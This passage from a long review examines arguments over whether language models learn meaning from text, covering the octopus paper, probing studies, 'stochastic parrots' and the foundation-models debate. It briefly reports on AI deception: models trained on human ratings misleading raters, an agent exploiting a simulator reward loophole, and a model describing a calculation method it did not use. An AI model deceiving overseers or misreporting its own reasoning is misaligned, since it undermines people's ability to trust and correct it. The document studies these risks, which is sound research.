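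Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the point about unit tests into mathematics. They gave the learner something better than a pile of code, an oracle that says whether two expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context c:

answer(e, e′, c) = 1 if value(e, c) = value(e′, c), and 0 otherwise

The learner may query the oracle any finite number of times about each expression, and must then write a representation of it. A second program, with no access to the oracle, must determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions are equal in that context.

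If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first one that does. "2+6" and "8" get the same position, so the second program only has to compare positions.

The learner can fail when an expression's value depends on context. An example is a family of programming languages, each with a secret number m, which may be infinite. Their programs contain a function that returns "true" if some number n is smaller than m. The learner must determine whether the function always means the same as "true". It asks about several values of n, the largest of them 1,000, and each time the answer is yes. Those answers fit an infinite m, but they also fit m = 1,001, where the function returns "false" for every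 n above 1,000. Whenever the learner stops asking, two languages remain that it cannot tell apart, so it must be wrong about one of them.

Merrill and colleagues regarded this as support for Bender and Koller, and it does show that the meaning of some languages cannot be recovered from such questions. But the standard is severe, because one error in one context counts as failure, even if the number involved is larger than anyone will ever write. They noted in a footnote that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of one million, about 20 questions are enough. They proved nothing about English, although they expected its extra complexity to make the task harder. The theorem is a poor guide to what a language model will be able to do, since useful systems make mistakes and work with texts of limited length.

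However, Michael did not think the octopus paper was wrong, only that its value lay elsewhere. A model stores claims that are true, claims that encyclopedias make and claims that most people believe. These largely overlap, and training does not distinguish the true ones, so whoever uses the model has to define what a fact is. Ajeya Cotra, who took scaling seriously, based her 2021 research proposal on the same gap between predicting text and telling people what they need to know.

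### Meaning without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Felix Hill, who worked at DeepMind, rejected the premise that meaning has to connect words with things. People understand "justice", which isn't an object, and "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to nothing that exists. They also understand "postage stamp", although no physical feature of stamps seems essential. Stamps made of clear glass, or larger than a house, would still be recognisable as stamps if people bought them and attached them to letters to get the letters delivered.

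On this view, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. The equation f = m × a, for example, doesn't define force, mass or acceleration, and most people who use it couldn't say what any of the three ultimately is, but they aren't talking nonsense. Reference is one part of a concept's role, important for some words and absent for others. Knowledge of what a word refers to can also grow, as when chemists found that water is H₂O and enriched a concept that already had meaning.

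Whether a model has learned such relations depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and nobody can determine that from the kind of data it trained on. Piantadosi and Hill thought it plausible that text reveals many of the relations, because people's concepts shaped the text. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because gravity produced them.

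Some of these examples don't count against Bender and Koller, who define meaning through communicative intent. People can intend to communicate about imaginary things, including accordions the size of an aphid. Bender and Koller also anticipated the general objection. They deliberately chose a broad working definition, and replied that a web of relations among words, however deep, leaves out what language is for. Neither side can prove the other wrong, because they use "meaning" for different things, both of them real. But Piantadosi and Hill do show that the impossibility of learning meaning from text comes from the definition. Someone who accepts that meaning is conceptual role has no reason to expect that training on text must fail.

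They gave a similar answer on intent. In one sense, a model that turns an internal representation into a sentence intends what the representation stands for. In another sense, an intention is a plan to achieve something by speaking. They thought large models probably do some implicit planning, though it is less sophisticated than people's. This was a guess about the inside of the network, and they offered much less evidence for it than for the claim about concepts.

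### Tasks carried out wholly in text

Bowman called the central claim sound under some mainstream definitions of meaning but pointed out that little follows from it. If a translation program built a rich internal model of the world from text alone and consulted it for every sentence, it would still translate without any meaning by Bender and Koller's definition. The definition therefore can't be used to predict how good the translations will be. The argument also has no strong implications for a model trained mostly on text and then on labels or pictures.

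Other researchers often overlooked this. One paper that Bowman cites credits Bender and Koller with showing that learning meaning from form is impossible, then offers a new technique for training language models on form. Readers would think better engineering might fix the problem. Another paper cites Bender and Koller for a claim about how well particular models perform, but their argument supports neither use.

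In 2018 researchers built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that accurate translation may not require understanding. If they rely on this, accurate translation can no longer count as evidence against their theory, but the theory also gives no reason to expect bad translations.

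Alignment researchers such as Kenton and colleagues, who had written about deception by agents that only produce text, cared most about what a system could do. A program that defrauds someone does harm whether or not it understands the word "money". Bowman's similar worry about present harms is that a company that can see its system working will not listen to researchers who say the system doesn't understand language, and may then ignore their warnings about bias as well.

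Contributors to alignment forums also treated the arithmetic sentence as a test of the theory, and thought the theory had failed. One of them argued that the octopus story is misleading because of its scale. O would learn little about bears from two people gossiping over a cable, but from a whole internet's worth of text he would learn that sticks have a certain weight, that rope can bind them together and that a hard enough blow hurts an animal. He could then give A useful advice without being able to recognise a bear. Another pointed out that a model can learn to play good chess from the moves of other people's games. That example is weaker, because chess moves do not refer to anything beyond the game.

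The failed prediction counts against Bender and Koller only if it followed from their theory. They evidently thought it did, since they attributed GPT-2's mistakes to its ignorance of meaning and extended the verdict to every pure language model. A defender can drop the appendices and still claim that text alone cannot, in principle, teach meaning, but the argument then gives no reason to think that language models will remain weak or harmless. Some critics overreached too, by taking it as obvious that current models understand text and inferring that the argument must contain a mistake. This assumes the definition of understanding that Bender and Koller reject. One contributor admitted that the forums' own favourite theory had seemed to support Bender and Koller's conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, had taught that the content of a belief lies in the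 experiences it leads one to expect, and by that standard text without experience looks empty too.

### Models of the world inside networks

Another reply relies on evidence from inside the networks, which researchers often gather with a probe, a small program that tests whether a fact can be read from a model's internal activity. By 2022 there was a fair amount of such evidence, and Piantadosi and Hill collected some of it. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained on text had recovered much of the geometry of colour, with similar colours close together. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that a language model needed only a few grounded examples to match its colour words to real colours, much as Michael's octopus does when it reaches the surface. Belinda Li and colleagues found that models keep track of objects and their states as a story goes on.

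The clearest case is Othello-GPT, a small GPT-type network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from games of the board game Othello. The network never saw a board or the rules, only the names of squares in the order of play, but it learned to make legal moves almost every time. The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and the best probes were wrong less than 2% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activity to match a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on that board.

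Those probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. In 2023 the alignment researcher Neel Nanda showed that a much simpler probe is enough if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, found that the network works out the board with many local rules. The network does have a model of the board, but seems to lack a single neat procedure for updating it.

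In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this kind of work to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how it adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the rough size of the answer, another determines that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, as a school textbook would, so the method it learned differs from the one it describes. The researchers also asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced those features with the ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

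These experiments show that training on text can produce more than a record of which words occur together. It is less clear how much they count against Bender and Koller's argument. Othello has a small board and exact rules, and the moves fully determine the position, whereas text about the world is incomplete and often false. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received training beyond prediction. A defender can also say that the researchers supplied the link between the network's activity and the game, because they already knew what a board is. Bender and Koller had made this reply in advance when they wrote that neural representations capture similarity but lack an interpretation. Bowman's imaginary translator shows that their definition would exclude even a perfect internal model of the world.

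### Bender's rejoinders

Bender answered some of the early critics in the conference discussion. She said that it didn't much matter when O could fool A, because the story was meant to show what is missing from a language model's input. On this view, critics who asked whether a real person would do any better against a bear had treated an illustration as a test. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it doesn't defend the sentence about arithmetic, because that sentence was a prediction.

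Bender also warned against judging a model by how its text reads, because people cannot help seeing meaning in words of a language they know. This is why users grew attached to ELIZA, a very simple chat program of the 1960s. In a test for the GPT-3 paper, people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Bender remarked to Michael that human abilities "extend far beyond generating journalistic prose". Michael agreed that the test was weak, but he objected that if every success only shows that the test was too easy, no evidence can ever count. At a symposium in 2015, someone asked a co-creator of a common-sense test what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that it would mean the test was not what they had thought it was. She turned out to be right, because the test contained patterns that made it easier than its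 creators had hoped, but a researcher who always gives this answer has stopped learning from experiments.

An example in Scott Aaronson's *On form versus meaning* (2022) can support both sides. Aaronson, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI a few months later to work on safety, asked GPT-3 for an essay proving that a system trained on form can never learn meaning. GPT-3 produced a passable essay, which explained that people sit on chairs and then claimed that such a system could never understand what a chair is for. When a reader suggested the opposite thesis, GPT-3 defended that as well. The first essay supports critics of the argument, because it correctly describes the use that such a system supposedly cannot understand. Together, the two essays support Bender's view, since a writer with a communicative intent would not normally argue for both theses. Aaronson thought that GPT-3 lacked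 any explicit model of the world beyond text, and was astonished at how far it got without one.

Bender has not changed her mind, and in 2025 she told the magazine *Quanta* that she believed the field's turn towards chatbots was "a dead end". By then she also objected to the costs and harms of large models, which she and others had discussed in the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots".

### What follows under each definition

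*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) distinguishes three views of understanding. Some people take it to be a mapping from words to meanings, and others take it to be reliable communication. Moore takes it to be having internal representations similar enough to the speaker's.

| What meaning or understanding is | Can a model learn it from text alone? | What follows about behaviour |
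|---|---|---|
| A link between words and things outside language | No, by definition | It cannot pick out a coconut or count dogs in a photograph without some further link. Nothing follows about tasks in text. |
| The speaker's communicative intent | Not by direct observation. Whether it can infer intent from text is an empirical question. | Some replies may go wrong, but the argument cannot say which. |
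| The value of an expression in every context (Merrill and colleagues) | Yes in some artificial languages, no in others | In the hard languages errors must occur somewhere, perhaps only in contexts nobody meets. |
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | At least partly | It depends on how many of the relations the model has learned. |
| Reliable communication | Only tests can show | This is the question of capability itself. |
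| Representations similar to a person's (Moore) | Perhaps, but researchers have to look inside to find out | Good behaviour is necessary but does not prove understanding. |

Bender and Koller's conclusion follows without further evidence only in the first row, which concerns a system with access only to text. They agreed that their argument does not cover a model with a camera or a modest amount of training on labelled pictures. In the chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues concluded that doubts about what future models could understand "may be premature". They did not think it obvious that such models would ever understand language, but they knew of no decisive reason why they couldn't. NLP researchers split almost evenly on a similar question in the 2022 survey.

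For general capability, the open questions are how much a model can infer from text, how much grounding it also needs, and what both would cost. Moore accepted that enough data and parameters should in theory produce a system whose messages are indistinguishable from a person's, but he doubted that it was affordable. Extrapolating from Google's PaLM, he estimated that a perfect score on a set of English tasks would take a model with about four trillion parameters and a budget of about $1 billion, which he thought infeasible. He expected that adding images and games would raise the cost. Researchers can test this objection to scaling by spending the money and measuring the results, and it does not depend on how "meaning" is defined.

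## "Stochastic parrots" as a claim about capability and risk

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued against making language models larger, drawing partly on Emily Bender's existing view that they have no access to meaning. It asked how big a language model can get before it is too big. In little more than two years, the largest models had grown from BERT's 340 million parameters to the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch-C. The paper warned about energy use, training data, misdirected research effort and readers who mistake machine text for a person's words. Only about two of its pages argue that the models do not understand language, but the title comes from those pages.

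Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the paper's four authors, led Google's team on AI ethics. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Google said she had resigned. It later dismissed Mitchell.

### What the phrase asserts

Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase while explaining why machine text seems coherent. To understand a sentence, a reader makes assumptions about who wrote it, what the writer believes and what knowledge they share. People do this even with a stranger's writing, and they cannot help doing it with a machine's. But a language model, they wrote, works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using the probabilities with which those forms combine, without reference to what they mean.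 They called such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning governed by chance.

The "stochastic parrots" description is imprecise about how language models work. GPT-3's success with three-digit sums suggests that it did more than repeat sequences it had seen. The description could still hold if a sequence can be as short as a single token, but then it would also apply to any person who writes with words they already know.

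Bender and colleagues also denied that a language model's text is based on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Whether a language model has intent depends largely on how one defines it, but researchers can look inside the network for a model of the world. The Othello-GPT experiments found one, so the denial was too broad as a claim about every network that learns from sequences. It may still describe much of what the models of 2021 wrote.

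"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text is not grounded in intent or in a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included anyone sharing thoughts with a listener. The artist and critic Salvaggio (2026), who respects the paper, went through the passage sentence by sentence and noted the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing that. He defends the claim by separating the words, which the data contains, from the intent behind them, which it does not. He had most trouble with the part about the reader's state of mind, because companies now use human feedback to fit a model's text to an imagined reader.

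A footnote in the 2021 paper suggests a more practical test of intent, which is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. A company that accepted liability for its chatbot's statements would seem to pass this test without changing the model. On this reading, part of what the parrot lacks is someone accountable for its output, which better engineering would not provide.

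### Energy, data and privacy

Bender and colleagues took their estimates of energy use and emissions from work by Emma Strubell and others. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes, but that figure includes an automated search for a good design, so a single training run would emit less. Training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues were mainly concerned about who would be harmed. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

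The environmental argument doesn't depend on whether the models understand anything, since a model that really understood English would use just as much electricity. A more capable model gives people more in return for that energy, but people in the Maldives, who are threatened by rising seas, may not share the benefits. People will also run a more useful model more often, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" notes that running a model may eventually use more energy than training it.

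"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that a very large collection of web text is not a fair sample of what people think. GPT-2's training pages came from links on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the data can make the problem worse. One large collection left out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which removed pornography but also pages that gay and transgender people wrote for one another. Models then learn from the text that remains, and BERT, for example, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words.

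The damage is also hard to measure, because some automated tools rate a sentence as more toxic merely for naming a marginalised group. Bender and colleagues therefore proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document. Otherwise they build up "documentation debt", in which a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

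These problems don't depend on a lack of understanding either, since people understand language and are still prejudiced. Anthropic's assistants kept their gender biases even after training on human feedback. Bowman, who objected to other parts of the paper, agreed about bias and saw no reason to think larger models would solve it. He added that even superhuman fairness on some measures might not be enough, because standards of fairness conflict and people sometimes defer more to a machine than to a person.

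Bender and colleagues noted that one of their risks does not depend on how coherent the text seems. A determined user can get a model to reproduce personal information from its training data. This risk comes directly from scaling, since larger models are more vulnerable to it than smaller ones.

### Research effort and fluent mistakes

The warning about wasted research effort depends much more on the claim about understanding. About 26% of the papers the authors sampled from three leading NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They thought researchers competing for high scores on tests of understanding might be wasting their effort if a model could "cheat its way through" them. If larger models did come to understand language, or to do the same work without understanding it, much of that effort was well spent.

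Part of the warning holds even then. The paper quotes the language researcher Karen Spärck Jones, who warned that treating a language model as a convenient tool may mean giving up any hope of insight into the task itself. A working translation system, for example, doesn't by itself explain translation. The expense of large models also keeps many researchers out. More than 90% of the world's languages, used by over a billion people, had little or no support from language technology, so a method that needs terabytes of text could not serve them all.

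"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claims more than is needed to show that fluent text can be dangerous. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, because a translation program had turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. This only required the program to make a mistake in normal-looking Hebrew and someone to trust it. A program that translated the phrase correctly would have done him no harm, even if it understood nothing. The risk depends on how often a system makes mistakes and how hard they are to notice, and neither can be worked out from a theory of meaning.

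In the other main example in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by contrast, the model does harm because it works. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could fill a message board with such text to make a recruit feel that he was among many like-minded people. A more capable model would write better propaganda, so this risk is more serious if the paper understates what language models can do.

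### The evidence that models do not understand

Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding. They relied partly on Bender and Koller's argument. Bowman showed that this argument yields no predictions about tasks done entirely in text. Bender and colleagues also cited experiments in which scores fell after researchers removed accidental clues from the test.

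The best of these was by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao. BERT had to read a claim and a reason for it, then choose which of two assumptions would connect them. At best, it got 77% right, close to the score of untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct answers, and BERT was relying on them. Niven and Kao added mirror-image questions so that these words appeared in wrong answers as often as in right ones, and BERT's score fell to about chance.

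Bowman objected to the other kind of evidence, which came from a filter called AFLite. It tests weak models on the questions and discards the ones they find easy. Bowman thought it misleading to call this a careful removal of false clues, and he used an extreme case to show why. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and researchers keep only the 100 it got wrong. The model will score zero on the new test, however capable it is. A careful person would also score zero on a test containing only questions where she disagreed with the majority, and in many of these data sets people disagree because the question is a matter of judgement.

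AFLite does not go that far, because it filters questions with weak models rather than the model being tested, and Bowman accepted that this avoids the worst of the problem. But a question can be easy because it contains a clue or because the models have learned the relevant skill, and the filter does not distinguish the two. Scores on the remaining questions can therefore be far too low, by an unknown amount.

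The objection doesn't refute Niven and Kao's result, and Bowman himself cited their work as a useful correction to exaggerated claims. The result shows that BERT could pass a test of reasoning without following the argument, but not that language models in general understand nothing or that later ones would fail in the same way. On Bowman's example, a common-sense test of working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with nearly the same architecture, got 96%. DeBERTa may have been relying on clues that nobody had noticed. People who suspected this of earlier models were sometimes right, but Niven and Kao could say so only after finding the clues.

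### Too much trust or too much competence

Most of the harm that Bender and colleagues describe comes from people trusting systems to do things they can't do well. Alignment researchers worry more about systems competent enough to be dangerous, such as the deceptive language agents that Kenton and colleagues described. People worried about misplaced trust will ask for labels, documentation and fewer deployments, while those worried about competence will want to know how to control highly capable systems.

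It's tempting to conclude that better models reduce the first danger while they increase the second. But misplaced trust does not simply disappear as models improve. Roughly,

harm = uses × error rate × share of errors that users miss × damage per error

Suppose a translation tool handles 1,000 messages a day and gets 10% of them wrong. Its users catch 80 of the 100 mistakes, so 20 get through. A better version gets only 1% wrong, but people now send it 10,000 messages a day and have mostly stopped checking. It still makes 100 mistakes, but users catch only 20, so 80 get through. These numbers are invented, and with others, fewer mistakes would get through than before. But Bender's worry about trust can remain valid even as the systems improve a good deal, provided she bases it on how people use them and not on what they can never do.

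The two groups also fear some of the same things. Effective propaganda is a danger that comes from a model's competence. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also ends with a warning that applications that believably mimic people bring a "risk of extreme harms", and language models get better at mimicry as they grow.

### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the parrots paper. On 31 March its four authors replied in a statement for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic text, and pointed out that they had made these proposals first.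 But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

They complained that the letter directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harms that were already happening. The harms they named were worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed the letter's focus to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted people such as gig workers, artists, and immigrants affected by automated border systems to have a say, and did not want the decisions left to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley.

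"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) urged the field to back away from ever larger language models. Two years later, its authors and the signatories of the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" both objected to the race for scale, but for nearly opposite reasons. The signatories feared that the systems were becoming too capable, while the paper's authors thought that voicing this fear advertised the systems.

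Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that the letter had cited the paper to support only one sentence. His reply addresses the charge of misusing the paper better than the charge of distraction. Bowman had made the stronger argument in 2021. He expected future language technology to have far larger effects, good and bad, than it had had so far. He argued that preparing for those effects, technically and politically, requires a clear picture of what systems can already do, and that outsiders won't act if researchers deny that there has been progress. He also listed present harms, citing the parrots paper, and treated an accurate account of capability as necessary for dealing with both present and future harms.

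The reply gave no evidence that attention to future risks had reduced attention to present ones. That charge also depends partly on the claim about capability. Time spent on powerful systems is wasted if they are imaginary, but if there is a fair chance that they are coming, the question is how to divide effort between present and future risks. The reply's point about blame holds in either case, because companies are responsible for what they build, whether it works badly or is dangerously capable.

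### Bender and her co-authors in 2025 and 2026

Bender still makes the capability claim. In 2025 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, published *The AI Con*. According to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), they argue that the technology is not intelligent, makes more mistakes than its sellers admit and relies on the hidden work of thousands of people. Bender told the newspaper that language models only manipulate form. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says much the same about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, calling their apparent intelligence a parlour trick.

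Bender also offers an explanation in the article for claims that the models can reason, suggesting that the system models how words are distributed in text and that the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. She says that high scores on a limited set of tests don't establish a general ability unless someone has a theory of how the system produces the answers. She finds it suspect when promoters of language models, among whom she counts Bowman, call the models' abilities mysterious. Asking for a theory is reasonable, and researchers who trace calculations inside models are trying to provide one. But Bender's own explanation needs one too, because "modelling how words are distributed" does not predict which problems a model will fail to solve.

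Bender gives one example that comes close to a prediction. A program has to translate "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French. The right pronoun depends on whom "they" refers to, which changes if "feared" becomes "advocated". Bender writes that patterns in text can approximate the answer but the general case requires understanding. DeBERTa's 96% was on a test of this kind of question. She can call that a good approximation, but that would mean a system without understanding can handle nearly all the cases, and the remaining disagreement would have little practical importance for a translator.

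Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, went further, arguing that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. That may be right, but no test result could count against it. Bender and Koller had made a risky prediction in 2020 about what language models couldn't do, but by 2026 the position's claim about intelligence no longer depended on performance. Bender and Inie also made a claim that can be checked and doesn't need a theory of meaning, because it concerns reliability. They said that systems described in human terms are likely to deliver less than their sellers promise.

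Salvaggio, a sympathetic reader, wrote in the 2026 Cybernetic Forests post *on flocks* that he was "stepping back" from the parrot metaphor when describing agentic systems, in which several model processes work on a task together. He prefers to call these systems "stochastic flocks".

The list of harms has changed too. When Bender (2025) summarised the parrots paper on a lecture slide, she included environmental harm, financial costs, undocumented data, and text that reproduces oppression or misleads people. She left out wasted research effort, the harm that depended most on the claim about understanding. Her encyclopedia article gives much more space to labour and accountability. Translators, for instance, get less of their old work and are offered less money to correct machine translations. Employers can do this whether the machine translates well or just well enough to save money. When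 a company lets software make a decision, it can also be harder to tell who is responsible, however good the decision is. Gebru still raised the environmental impact of data centres when she talked to the journalist Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*.

Bender and Hanna argue in their book that nobody should expect a catastrophe. This claim depends more than the others on the models being weak. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026), Bender said that people who warn that AI will kill everyone tell the same story as people who promise that it will solve everything. She called the story fiction and a way to sell the technology.

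Some companies may well have that motive, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. Bender's argument mirrors Gwern Branwen's complaint that academics would have been reassuring about AI whatever the facts were. If a company would warn of danger whether or not it existed, its warnings are not evidence either way. The motive also doesn't explain Paul Christiano's warnings in 2016, when he was not selling a chatbot. To dismiss the danger, Bender would have to show that the systems will remain too unreliable to cause a catastrophe, not just that there is no mind behind the text.

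## The "foundation model" label and the case of the deep-learning sceptics

In August 2021 Stanford University responded to many of the harms listed in the parrots paper by opening a research centre for large models, the Center for Research on Foundation Models. The centre began with a 200-page report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) attributed to more than 100 researchers. A two-day workshop followed a week later. The new name "foundation models" started a dispute, in which several well-known researchers explained why they did not expect such models to lead to general intelligence.

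### What Stanford meant by a foundation model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others) defines a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Developers generally train it by self-supervision, in which the training task comes from the data itself, such as guessing a hidden word, so nobody has to label the data. GPT-3 and BERT are foundation models, and so is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text.

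The Stanford researchers thought the change was in how people used the technology, which they acknowledged was not new. Before 2019, pre-training language models was one specialism within NLP. Afterwards, almost all the best NLP systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT. The researchers called this homogenization. They used "emergence" for behaviour that arises from training without anyone designing it, such as GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a prompt. They found the combination unsettling because every system built on a model inherits its flaws, and flaws that arise in training without being designed are hard to find.

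"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" also says that scale makes these models powerful. It does not claim that scale is enough for general capability, and the word "foundation" was chosen partly because a foundation is unfinished.

### Four pages on AI safety

Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote the report's chapter on AI safety and alignment. It takes up four pages, while the chapters on inequity, misuse, the environment and other social questions take up more than 30. But the chapter gave safety research a place in a mainstream academic document, and the four acknowledged that such research had been marginal within AI. They drew on Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and the DeepMind paper on language agents, and also cited Gwern Branwen's essay for the finding that commas improve GPT-3's addition.

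Most earlier safety research dealt with reinforcement learning, where a program may find a loophole in its reward. One program for landing aircraft got a perfect score by applying huge forces that exploited a flaw in the simulator. A model that only predicts text has no such reward. Tamkin and his co-authors argued that it could still pick up goal-directed behaviour from its data. People write to persuade one another, so a model that predicts persuasive text well may learn to reason and argue. A robot that learns by copying videos of people might punch its operator if some of the videos show boxing.

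They described two ways future models might contribute to a catastrophe. If the same model runs parts of the power grid, weapons and their backup systems, one flaw could make all of them fail together. Institutions might also use models to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit or GDP, and damage what the measure leaves out.

A sceptic about scaling can easily accept the first of these dangers, since it only requires that people rely widely on a model that sometimes fails. Tamkin and his co-authors asked readers to believe only that much. They wrote that current models may be far from posing such risks, and added in a footnote that safety research does not require certainty that advanced AI is achievable.

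Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, praised the report but thought it too timid. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) complained that the report identified emergence and homogenization without following them to their conclusions. By emergence he meant a change in kind caused by a change in quantity, as when ice melts. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic had appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size, so an ability such as hacking might also appear before anyone was ready for it. He estimated that new abilities take between six months and five years to become widespread, whereas institutions often take years or decades to respond. Homogenization would slow the response further, because a model is hard to replace once everything depends on it.

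Steinhardt also expected models to become deceptive, because developers increasingly train them on human ratings. A model can earn a good rating by misleading the rater, and a model that plans better will be better at misleading. This argument is about incentives, so it would apply even if every ability arrived gradually. The arithmetic example can't support the prediction, since it shows that an ability can arrive quickly but not which ability will come next.

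### Malik on castles in the air

At the workshop, Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air". He explained in *Response on "Foundation Models"* that he objected to the idea that language models could be a template for all AI research, and he allowed that the Stanford researchers might not have meant anything so strong. He accepted the basic method. In 2014 his own group had been among the first to train a network on a large general collection of images and then fine-tune it to detect objects.

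Malik accepted the embodiment hypothesis, which is common in cognitive science and holds that intelligence develops as an agent senses its surroundings and acts on them. He thought AI needed perception, physical interaction, common-sense physics, some understanding of other minds, and language grounded in all of these, though he did not think it had to grow up like a baby. He called language models "quite useful castles", but they lacked this grounding and had so far shown their power only in "narrow" settings.

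Malik made a forecast about which methods are likely to produce broad intelligence, whereas Bender and Koller argued from a definition of meaning. A text-trained system that handled the physical world well would therefore count against his forecast. "Narrow" was already a debatable description of GPT-3, which could attempt many tasks that nobody had trained it to do, though all of them were tasks in text.

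Malik's advice about research does not depend on the forecast being right. Anyone planning research must divide effort between exploiting the method that works best now and exploring others. After more than 40 years in AI, he thought the field habitually put too much into the current favourite. Google, Facebook and Microsoft had good reason to invest in language models, so he wanted universities to back many different ideas. Christiano's case for prosaic alignment used similar reasoning to recommend the opposite. If a one-in-ten chance of success justifies working on existing methods, a similar chance that they fail justifies working on something else, and a field with thousands of researchers can do both.

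### Pearl on learning from data

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causal reasoning, asked on Twitter what scientific principle would let foundation models escape the theoretical limits of "data-centric methods". He did not state those limits in the tweet, but he had studied them for decades, and a simple case illustrates them.

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are always either both on or both off, each half of the time. Perhaps X controls Y, or perhaps Y controls X. Write do(X = on) for an experiment in which somebody switches X on by hand, overriding whatever normally controls it. Then

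if X controls Y: P(Y = on | do(X = on)) = 1

if Y controls X: P(Y = on | do(X = on)) = 1/2

An observer who only watches the lamps cannot tell the two arrangements apart, however long they watch. They have to touch a lamp or already know something about the wiring. More data of the same kind does not help, so a larger model trained on that data does not help either.

This is a theorem, and scaling can't get around it. But a language model's training data also includes what people have written about the lamps, such as reports of experiments and statements about which lamp controls which. Julian Michael's point about unit tests applies too, because ordinary text contains some of the information that a passive observer would miss. A model can therefore learn a lot about causes second-hand. Pearl's limit still applies when the model has to find a new cause from observations alone, as it does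 for a human scientist who can't run an experiment.

A system that acts and observes the results is better able to learn about causes. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) made this point about robots, which can test and revise causal hypotheses, while passive systems typically learn correlations. The panel added that a body is not strictly necessary. A program that runs code and reads the error messages is also experimenting, though only on software.

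### Marcus and Davis on reliability

Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, both of New York University, wrote the longest critique. A foundation, they argued, is something on which people can safely build. Programmers can write a word processor because the operating system underneath stores and retrieves files almost perfectly. Large pre-trained models could do almost anything well enough for a demonstration, but very little reliably. Marcus and Davis, in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, listed seven things that they thought a general intelligence must have:

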